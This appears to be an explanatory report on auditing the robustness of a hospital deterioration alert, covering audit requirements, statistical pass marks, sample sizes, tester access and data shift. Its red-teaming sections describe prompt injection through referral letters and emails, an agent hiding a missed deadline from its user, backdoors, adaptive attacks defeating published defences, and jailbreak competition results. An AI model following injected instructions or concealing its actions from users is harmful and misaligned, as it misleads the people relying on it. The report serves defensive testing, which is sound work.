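An October 2026 study by Owotogbe and colleagues is the most direct attempt so far to establish what a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records from the research literature, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. These include defining the claim, justifying exclusions, checking the quality of test data and stating what the auditor could not inspect. The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement on a five-point scale. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and every requirement had at least 71.9% agreement. The researchers added a 44th requirement, on outside suppliers, after comments from two respondents, but nobody has rated it.

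The survey measured opinion, so it doesn't show that audits which follow the list find more faults or prevent more harm. In it, 87.5% of respondents agreed that an audit should check its data, but that is hard to disagree with. The respondents were also fairly new to the work. About 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. More than half were aged 18 to 24. Of the 1,720 people invited, 143 replied. The literature search required words such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it may have missed technical studies.

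The researchers accept that nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit. They suggest that several auditors assess the same system, some with the list and some without, to see whether the list makes their conclusions more consistent. For now, the 44 requirements are a sensible set of questions to ask before a test, but a company's ability to answer them all does not show that its system is robust.

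### Choosing the conditions

The hospital needs a reason for testing with a fifth of the values missing rather than a tenth or a half. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) separate "robustness of what" (the performance that must hold steady) from "robustness to what" (the disturbances the system must withstand). They argue that which disturbances matter depends on the system's use, its data and the type of model. For example, protection against attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

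The hospital can start with the intended use. The alert runs all night, when the laboratory is slower, and covers new patients who have had few tests. Suppose the hospital's logs show that on the worst nights of last winter, a fifth of the expected results had not arrived when the alert ran. The company could then justify testing with a fifth of the values missing. The testers might add a harsher run, with half the values missing, to learn where the alert breaks down.

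Past incidents can suggest test conditions that a description of the intended use would not. The hospital's incident reports might show that the laboratory once changed the units of a blood test without warning. The company's support records may include similar cases from other hospitals.

Foreseeable misuse is harder to research because it may not have happened yet. Nurses might skip routine checks on patients with low estimates, or a children's ward might switch the alert on. The best source is probably the people who work there, including the night shift.

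To identify dependencies, Owotogbe and colleagues suggest using a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components, and the AI equivalent, which also covers models and datasets. For each item, the testers can ask what would happen if it failed, slowed down or changed. In version 3.2, the list would include the laboratory feed, the language model, the server and the messaging service. Buscemi and colleagues' table of checks for the EU's AI Act can help expose gaps, since it also covers extreme loads and unusual cases.

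The language model is a difficult item on the hospital's list because another company supplies it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, a design for hiring software that incorporates another company's language model, developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Under the AI Act, the provider of the finished system is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical information needed to demonstrate it. The alert's provider is in the same position. It can test the language model on a thousand letters, but it may not know what data the model was trained on. The model should still be inside the system boundary, because a misread letter can change a patient's estimate.

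### Justifying what the test leaves out

This exercise will produce more conditions than it is practical to test. It makes sense to rank them by likelihood and potential harm, and to move a condition up the list if nobody would notice the failure. For example, staff are less likely to report an alert that uses yesterday's blood results than a blank screen, because nothing shows them that the alert is using old data.

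Every omission needs a written reason that someone else can check. "The software rejects patients under 18" is a good reason to leave out children, provided that somebody has tried to enter one. "Attacks are unlikely" needs evidence about who can reach the hospital's network. A shortage of money is an honest reason, but it doesn't show how the system would perform under the omitted condition. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to limit their conclusions to what they assessed when resources are limited. If the hospital cannot afford to test altered referral letters, it can still publish its result for missing laboratory values, but it should not call the alert robust to bad inputs in general.

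### Context and comparability

Tamponi and colleagues use two studies of medical image classifiers to show how much tests can differ. Both classifiers were neural networks of the same broad type. In the first study, researchers trained a kidney cancer classifier on tissue images from one collection, tested it on images from another, and subjected it to six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups compared AUROC before and after the disturbance, but a small fall in one study is not evidence of how much the disturbance in the other would matter.

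The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued for a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, and wants the general ones to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues conclude that a single general standard would be too vague to guide a test. They propose general standards for common principles and vocabulary, standards for each field that list its main risks, and a shared, regularly updated collection of methods to help providers choose their tests.

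They are probably right about the choice of conditions, but results from different conditions are much harder to compare. If one vendor reports 84% sensitivity with a tenth of laboratory values missing, and another reports 78% with a third missing, the hospital cannot tell which alert is better. A vendor that chooses its own conditions can also choose easy ones. Among Owotogbe and colleagues' respondents, 83% agreed that audits should use standardised metrics, and 86% agreed that assessments should fit the field.

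A workable compromise would be for every vendor of deterioration alerts to run the same few tests and for each hospital to add its own. The shared tests would let hospitals compare products, and the local ones would cover each hospital's own conditions, such as a slow laboratory. This would cost more than either set alone, and someone would have to keep the shared tests up to date.

### Where the pass mark comes from

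A pass mark is a judgement about how much failure people can accept, and it can't be derived from statistics. The hospital's doctors and nurses might decide that an alert that finds fewer than 80% of deteriorations isn't worth the interruptions it causes. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) reports interviews in which experts agreed that setting the limits first was essential. How well this worked depended on whether the people with a stake in the system took part.

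The hospital could instead set a relative mark, such as a fall of no more than five percentage points from normal performance. A relative mark exposes fragility well, but it would pass a system that finds 50% of deteriorations under normal conditions and 48% under adverse ones. An absolute mark, such as 80%, would fail that system. A hospital can use both marks, but should then say whether the system must meet both.

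Changing the pass mark after testing weakens the result, even when the reason is good. Epstein set a mark of 90% before testing any model and raised it to 95% after seeing results, arguing that one error in ten is too many when a rule decides a subsidy or a vaccine. Epstein disclosed the change and showed that the final verdict on the best model was the same under either mark. Without that disclosure, readers could not have known that the mark had been raised, making failure more likely.

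### Whether 79% is a fail

Suppose the testers run version 3.2 on the records of past patients, 200 of whom deteriorated. The alert finds 172 of the 200 (86%) with normal data and 158 (79%) with a fifth of the laboratory values missing.

Another 200 patients would have given slightly different figures. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true sensitivities that fit the result reasonably well; if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Epstein and Qiu and colleagues both use the Wilson interval, which works well for percentages. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of deteriorations and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

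(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The interval is about 80.5% to 90.1% for the normal run and 72.8% to 84.1% for the run with missing values. The table adds a hypothetical result of 162 to show how the verdict can depend on the rule.

| Deteriorations found | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate must reach 80% | Lower bound must reach 80% | Whole interval must lie on one side of 80% |
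|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 of 200 (normal data) | 86% | 80.5–90.1% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 162 of 200 (imaginary) | 81% | 75.0–85.8% | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
| 158 of 200 (values missing) | 79% | 72.8–84.1% | Fail | Fail | Undecided |

If the rule requires only the estimate to reach 80%, the run with missing values fails by two patients. This rule is simple, but the result depends heavily on luck. An alert with a true sensitivity of 77% would still pass nearly one test in five.

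If the lower bound has to reach 80%, the alert must find at least 172 of the 200 patients, which is exactly how many it found in the normal run. If a clerk had wrongly recorded one of those 172 as deteriorating within 24 hours of a message, when the alert had really missed that patient, correcting the error would reduce the lower bound to 79.95% and the alert would fail. Even an alert with a true sensitivity of 86% would pass this test only slightly more than half the time. The company can improve that chance by testing more patients.

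Qiu and colleagues show the effect of each kind of leniency. They required the lower bound on the accuracy of accepted diagnoses to reach 95%. In a group of 599 patients with abdominal pain, 96.67% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. The researchers then split the patients at random 200 times, each time using 300 of them to decide whether the system qualified. Each split had about 150 accepted diagnoses, so the rule allowed roughly three errors, and the system qualified in only 35 of the 200 splits.

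They also tried a laxer rule, which required about 84% confidence instead of 95%, on the liver cancer records without radiologists' conclusions. The system qualified in 22.5% of the splits, and each time it qualified, it missed the 95% target on the remaining patients. Under the stricter rule, such false passes occurred in at most 3.5% of splits in any setting they tested.

For a claim about patients' safety, the lower bound is better, because the company is asking the hospital to rely on at least 80% and should have good evidence for it. The rule must also include the method for calculating the bound. Qiu and colleagues use a one-sided 95% bound, which replaces 1.96 with about 1.64. The hospital's alert would then need to find 170 deteriorations instead of 172.

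Epstein's rule allows a third verdict, undecided, so that weak evidence of success isn't treated as proof of failure. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. Because the interval includes 95%, the verdict is undecided and more questions are needed. The hospital's run with missing values is also undecided. The ward still has to decide what to do tonight, and an undecided result doesn't justify relying on the alert when values are missing. Epstein also warns that the rule sets no maximum number of questions, and that checking repeatedly as questions are added raises the chance of a wrong verdict. The hospital should therefore set a maximum before it starts testing.

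### How many cases a test needs

Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warns that many studies of prediction models on new patients are too small to give reliable answers, and recommends calculating the size for each model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb. Whittle and colleagues supply a formula for sensitivity:

*N* = *S*(1 − *S*) / (*SE*² × *φ*).

Here *N* is the total number of patients, *S* is the expected sensitivity and *φ* is the share of patients who deteriorate. *SE* is the standard error, which equals the desired width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. Whittle and colleagues suggest a width of 0.1 (ten percentage points) or less.

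With an expected sensitivity of 80%, a ten-point interval requires about 246 deteriorations. If 5% of ward patients deteriorate, the testers need records for about 4,920 patients. A five-point interval requires four times as many, or about 19,700. The testers need fewer patients when a larger share deteriorate. In Whittle and colleagues' COVID-19 example, 43% deteriorated, so 413 patients were enough for a ten-point interval at the 30% threshold. The same precision on the hospital's wards would require about 3,500.

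Even a narrow interval may include the pass mark. The next table shows roughly how many deteriorations the testers need for the lower end of the Wilson interval to reach 80%.

| Observed sensitivity | Deteriorations needed | Patients needed if 5% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62 | 1,240 |
| 86% | 171 | 3,420 |
| 84% | 385 | 7,700 |
| 82% | 1,537 | 30,740 |

If the alert kept finding 79% of deteriorations when values were missing, it would take about 6,150 deteriorations, or 123,000 patients, for the whole interval to fall below 80%. A hospital should not wait for that many cases, and would do better to ask the company to improve how the alert handles missing results, then test the new version on patients whose records the company has not used.

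Testers can't enlarge the sample by running the same 200 patients five times, but repeated runs can show whether a language model reads the same letter differently each time. In Epstein's work, two identical runs of one model disagreed on 2.8% of the results, and the confidence intervals do not include this variation.

### Comparing the two runs

The hospital will also want to know whether the missing values made the alert worse. The fall from 86% to 79% may be more than chance even though the intervals for the two runs overlap. The testers used the same 200 patients both times, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing such results case by case and reporting an interval for the difference, because this cancels out the variation that both runs share.

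Suppose that with values missing, the alert lost 18 of the 172 deteriorations it had found and picked up 4 that it had missed. That is a net loss of 14 patients, or seven percentage points, and a standard approximate formula gives an interval of about 2.5 to 11.5 points. The missing values therefore did harm. If the testers had used two separate groups of 200 patients, the interval would have run from about −0.4 to 14.4 points, and they could not have ruled out chance. They should keep the result for each patient, because the narrower interval cannot be calculated from the two totals alone.

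### Who should run the test

The company's engineers know the alert best and can trace a failure to its cause, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. An outside tester has less reason to be gentle but may know less about where to look. An outside tester is also not necessarily independent, and Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that an audit disclose who chose and paid the auditor and whether the auditor helped build or run the system.

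The hospital's staff may know things that the company's engineers could not learn from the code. A ward nurse, for example, may know that results from one clinic always arrive late. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, and that nobody has a complete view of a complex system.

What testers can conclude depends on what they can examine:

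| Access | What the tester can examine | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | How often the system failed on the cases tried, but seldom why |
| White-box | The model's internal values and calculations as well | Which part of the model is involved in a failure, and which inputs are likely to cause others |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Whether the company's evidence supports its claim, if the records are accurate |

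One failure in a black-box test is enough to prove that a system has a weakness, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it has none. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that testers who can only submit inputs cannot efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on the techniques they use. Giving testers more access helps, but it increases the risk that a developer's trade secrets leak.

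People also use "grey-box" for access between black-box and white-box, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In *Expanding External Access*, it includes limited access to the model's internal values. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to logs, prompts and configuration but not the model's internals, which is what an organisation typically has when it uses another company's model. A report should therefore list what the testers could access.

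Outside testers often lack the access and assurances they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that developers decide how much access testers get to the most advanced models, and that this access is often only black-box. Developers also often refuse to promise that they will not train on the test questions, so a later version may do well because it was trained on them.

For version 3.2, the company could run the test on its own equipment while an outside tester chooses the patients and keeps their outcomes secret until the alert has produced its estimates. This would make it hard for the company to tune the alert to the test. Both would have only black-box access to the language model, so they could report how often it misread the letters they tried, but not whether it would read them the same way after its developer's next update.

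## Testing against deliberate attack

Someone could write a referral letter to mislead version 3.2 of the hospital's alert. The letter might include a sentence telling the language model to ignore the patient's heart failure, and the alert would then underestimate the patient's risk. Testers could run a thousand ordinary letters, or remove half the laboratory values, and never find this weakness. To find it, they have to act like attackers, which is called red-teaming.

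### The main kinds of attack

An attacker can cause an error by changing an input, for example by lowering a patient's recorded heart rate. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which small change will do the most damage. With only black-box access, the attacker has to query the model and learn from its answers, or develop an attack on a different model and hope that it transfers (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, 2025).

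Prompt injection exploits a weakness in how language models receive information. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), explains that the developer's instructions and outside data usually reach the model as a single input, so the model may treat a sentence in an email as a command. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model break its developer's rules.

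An injection can also make the model conceal what it has done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that marks a message about a critical deadline as read and gives the user a normal-looking summary that omits it. Testers therefore have to check what the system did as well as what it reported.

Corrupted training data is harder to test for. If it makes a model worse in general, ordinary tests may reveal the damage. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The National Academies committee considers testing every possible trigger intractable. It recommends making the data hard to tamper with and having testers simulate a backdoor attack to see whether the system's monitoring detects it. The alert's provider could simulate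 an attack on a copy of the risk model, but it can't inspect the training data of the language model it rents.

Attackers may also want private data. Some reconstruct training records from a model's answers, which can work even with limited access to the model. Others get a system to disclose records it can look up. To test for either, the company could add invented patient records to a copy of the system and count how many the testers recover.

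The committee also warns that traditional threats, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, often outweigh those specific to AI. An intruder who controls the hospital's server can switch the alert off. The hospital therefore needs ordinary security testing as well.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model describes the attackers a test is meant to represent: what they want, what they know, what they can change and what they can spend. Without one, a 12% attack success rate could describe a bored teenager or a team with a copy of the model. Suppose version 3.2 has a filter that rejects letters containing suspicious instructions. The hospital's threat model might cover two attackers:

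| | Attacker who alters a letter | Intruder in the hospital's network |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep a deteriorating patient's estimate below the threshold | The same |
| Knows | Which language model the alert uses and how the filter works | The risk model's inputs and the threshold |
| Can change | The text of one patient's letter | One patient's recorded heart rate and blood pressure |
| Can observe | Nothing at the hospital, but can practise on the same language model elsewhere | The patient's estimate after each change |
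| Can spend | 40 hours and $5,000 | One night |

Security researchers usually assume that attackers know a system's design, because a defence that depends on secrecy can fail as soon as the design leaks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker against a defence called MELON. MELON runs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) a second time on a harmless dummy task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with that information.

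An attacker's chances also depend on what they can observe. An intruder who sees an estimate fall from 60% to 52% knows that the last change helped, while one who sees only whether the alert fired learns much less. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes three kinds of attacker targeting agents that browse the web. The first uses a fixed pop-up and web page without knowing the defence. The second can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack. The third reuses pages developed against a different agent and never queries the target, much like someone who practises on the hospital's language model elsewhere.

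The effort put into an attack can be measured in attempts, hours or money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to make each of four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A limit is more useful to a hospital, provided the hospital reports it with the result.

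A threat model can give attackers unrealistic advantages while also restricting what they can do. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Few real attackers would have this information. But they controlled only part of one document and could not follow up after the agent replied. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not study longer ones.

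### Starting with a fixed set

The simplest test uses attacks written in advance. The hospital's testers could take the letters of 300 past patients who deteriorated and whom the alert flagged, add a prepared attack to each, and run the altered letters through a copy of version 3.2. An attempt succeeds if the alert no longer flags the patient. The testers should also rerun the original letters, since some warnings may disappear without any attack.

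A program can judge success here by checking whether the alert sent a message. Success is harder to judge in other systems. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, they also used an AI model to score whether the agent's reply concealed the attack. An attack that did harm but left visible signs counted as a failure, so their success rates exclude some harmful actions. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, in case the automated judge had scored a failed attack as a success.

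A fixed set of attacks takes little work to run, and the testers can run it again on version 3.3 and compare the results. It also finds known weaknesses that nobody has corrected. However, a system that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the set.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose all 300 attempts fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this probability 5%:

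(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If an attack fails in every one of a series of independent attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its true success rate. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out an attack that works one time in a hundred.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 5%, the testers would need an upper bound of about 0.05% per attempt, which takes roughly 5,840 test attempts without a success.

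These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true of the testers' own attempts. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack many times. If the 300 letters contain only ten ideas, each in 30 wordings, and all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have only ten independent attempts and the upper bound is about 26%.

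An attacker who learns breaks the assumption in another way, because each failure provides information about the defence and makes the next attempt more likely to work. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure. The attacker then has a 43% chance of succeeding within 10 tries and a 90% chance within 20. If the chance stayed at 1%, those figures would be 10% and 18%. Once an attack has worked, the attacker can also use it again.

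Repeating the same attack may help less than the formula predicts. CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, and its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. But the average hid large differences, as repeated attacks worked much better on some tasks than on others. CAISI therefore suggests reporting each task separately, especially since the consequences range from a harmless email to the theft of a user's files.

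### Letting the attacker adapt

An adaptive test replaces the prepared attacks with an attacker, either a person or a program, who reads the system's response and tries something better. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model that writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. Nasr and colleagues also used methods that calculate promising changes from the model's internals, train an attacking model by rewarding success, or repeatedly alter the best attacks.

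Testers should develop attacks on one set of cases and measure them on another, because an attack may work only on the cases used to develop it. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing attacks on some office tasks and trying them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular organisation.

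Nasr and colleagues found similar gaps when they attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| System under attack | Success rate of existing attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
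| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which emphasise the user's real request (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |

Developers can prepare a defence for attacks they have seen, so a low success rate for those attacks may show little more than that the preparation worked. The figures for adaptive attacks have limits too. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, and had plenty of computing power. Their results show that a determined attacker could break these defences, but not that an ordinary criminal would. Newer models have also since replaced all those in the table.

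People were still better attackers than programs in that study. In a competition with more than 500 participants, the humans collectively beat every defence they faced. On a selected subset of the same problems, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. That gap may have narrowed since. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model that the company trained to attack its other models, partly because its newest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

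Suppose two testers who know how the hospital's filter works spend 40 hours attacking version 3.2. They find their first successful letter after six hours. They then try their best attack on 100 letters they have not used before, and it succeeds on 31. The earlier result of no successes in 300 was correct, but it applied only to attackers who never changed their approach.

### What the competitions found

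Public competitions let far more people attack a system than a company could employ. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran two large ones with support from AI developers and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, and Dziemian and colleagues cover the second.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
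| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Attackers broke every model in both competitions. The similar overall rates don't show that security stayed the same, because the models, tasks and rules differed. The rates also depend on whether researchers count individual attempts or user sessions. In the 2025 competition, the average success rate by session was 12.7%. For extracting confidential information, the rate by session was 7.8% when attackers typed to the agent directly and 29.8% when they hid instructions in outside data.

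A model that resists nearly every attack can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result in the 2026 report, with about 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts succeeding, but participants still beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%, and participants beat it in all 37.

Successes kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. For several models, the success rate rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it. A test that stopped after 300 attempts would have missed this rise. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers had removed only exact duplicates, so the total of 8,648 includes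 many near-duplicates.

The results also help explain why testing with a fixed set of attacks can mislead. The researchers took attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them against others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tested a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones could report zero successes and learn almost nothing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions particularly for models that already resist known attacks.

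Success rates also give little information about how hard the attackers had to work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in each, meaning an attack that works for many kinds of forbidden request. The first took ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. A test that recorded only whether each system was broken would have missed this improvement. The improvement was in safeguards against biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and AISI found other areas much easier to attack.

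By July 2026, FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The $14,000 estimate reflects only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better attacker might spend less. Competitions also continue. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a new one for AI agents with $300,000 in prizes.

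### Retesting after a fix

If the company improves its filter and releases version 3.2.1, the testers should start by replaying each successful attack several times. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the Claude and GPT models where those attacks had first succeeded, at least half worked again, but many failed. If an attack works half the time, one failed replay is weak evidence of a fix, but five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

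Next, the testers should try close variants of the attack, since the company may have blocked the original wording without fixing the weakness. Then they need to start a new adaptive attack with full knowledge of the fix, because a model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor did, but CAISI still reached an 81% success rate with attacks designed for it.

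The testers have to tell the company about the weakness, but they can hold back some of the successful letters for the retest so the company cannot train on them. For the same reason, a developer that uses an automated attacker such as GPT-Red to improve a model should have someone else attack the finished version.

A fix can also do harm. Many of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues collected looked like ordinary business text, and filters could not have caught them without rejecting many more genuine inputs. If the hospital's new filter rejects genuine letters, the alert loses information about real patients. The testers therefore need to repeat the normal sensitivity test on version 3.2.1.

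Say that the hospital had agreed beforehand to accept a success rate of at most 5% after 40 hours of attack. Against version 3.2.1, the testers need 19 hours to find a working letter, and their best attack succeeds on 12 of 100 new letters. The fix has roughly tripled the time needed and cut the success rate from 31% to 12%, but the alert still misses the agreed limit. The hospital could stop sending letters to the language model until the company has a better fix.

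### Certified robustness

Nasr and colleagues point out that even a long attack without a success does not prove that a defence works. Some models can be given certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that changing a given input by less than a stated amount cannot alter the model's output.

Randomised smoothing is a widely used way to obtain one, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The software makes many copies of a patient's measurements, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original measurements shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. The guaranteed radius is

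*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and *p*_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. When the only answers are "alert" and "no alert", *p*_B is 1 − *p*_A and the formula simplifies to *R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*_A).

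Suppose the testers express each vital sign in standard deviations among ward patients and add noise with *σ* = 0.5. For one patient, 920 of 1,000 noisy copies produce an alert, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 90%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. If one standard deviation of heart rate is 20 beats a minute, an intruder who alters only the heart rate must change it by at least about 12.8 beats a minute to silence this patient's alert.

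Within that radius, the guarantee covers every attacker, including one who knows the whole system and has unlimited money. No red team can offer such a guarantee. But the radius limits the combined size of all the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the intruder changes heart rate and blood pressure by half a standard deviation each, the combined change is about 0.71, which is outside the guarantee. An intruder who can type any number into the record has no reason to keep the changes within the radius.

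The guarantee also doesn't show that the model's answer is correct, only that it is stable. If the smoothed model wrongly gives "no alert" for a deteriorating patient, that error can also have a large certified radius. The testers should therefore report the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags correctly with a radius of at least some chosen value, such as 0.5. Adding more noise can extend the radius, but it also blurs the differences between patients and may make the model less accurate. The proof applies only to the smoothed model, so the hospital would have to run the model on all those noisy copies every hour for every patient.

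Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act regulates whole systems, while robustness research mostly concerns models. A certificate for the risk model would not cover poisoned training data, stolen records or a disabled messaging service. It would not cover referral letters either, because this form of smoothing needs numerical inputs, and adding a sentence to a letter is not a small numerical change. The hospital could certify the alert against small changes to vital signs, but it would still need people to try attacking the system through the letters.

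## Testing against changed data and poor inputs

If the hospital stops sending referral letters to the language model, an attacker loses one way to interfere with the alert. But the alert can still fail without an attack if the hospital admits different patients, treats them differently, or gives the software fewer and later results. Testers can simulate most of these changes using past patients' records, but they need to know which kind of change they are simulating, because an alert may work under one and fail under another.

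### Three kinds of data shift

Let *X* stand for a patient's inputs and *Y* for the outcome, which is whether the patient deteriorates. There are two ways to break down how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y*|*X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X*|*Y*).

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) lists three kinds of shift: covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. P(*Y*|*X*) is the probability of the outcome among patients with given inputs, and P(*X*|*Y*) is the probability of the inputs among patients with a given outcome.

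In covariate shift, P(*X*) changes and P(*Y*|*X*) stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a ward for frail older people. An 85-year-old with a particular set of readings is as likely to deteriorate as before, but the alert now assesses many more such patients and may have been trained on very few. Staff can detect this shift without knowing any outcomes by comparing this month's ages and readings with those in the test data.

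In label shift, P(*Y*) changes and P(*X*|*Y*) stays the same. During a bad flu season, 10% of patients might deteriorate instead of 5%, while those who deteriorate have the same sorts of readings as before. The alert's sensitivity and AUROC do not change, but its estimates are now too low. The correction multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (0.10/0.90) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ old odds × 2.1.

A patient with an estimated risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. The corrected odds are about 0.53, which is a risk of 35%.

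Without outcome data, staff can see label shift only indirectly. If the alert flags 86% of the patients who deteriorate and 10% of the others, it flags 13.8% of all patients when 5% deteriorate and 17.6% when 10% do. Staff can see that rise the same day. But a new ward full of frail patients could produce the same rise, so staff can't tell the cause from the number of alerts.

In concept drift, P(*Y*|*X*) changes. Suppose doctors start using a drug that stops many infections from getting worse. A patient with the same readings as one from last year now has a lower risk, and the alert overstates it. The inputs may look the same as before, so staff can measure this shift only once they know the outcomes. But someone who knows about the drug can predict the problem and plan a test.

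### Later periods and other hospitals

A test on data from a later period is the easiest to build because the hospital already has the records. The testers choose a date, confirm that the company used no data from after it to train or adjust the alert, and run the unchanged software on the patients who came afterwards. The period should include a winter if that is when the wards struggle.

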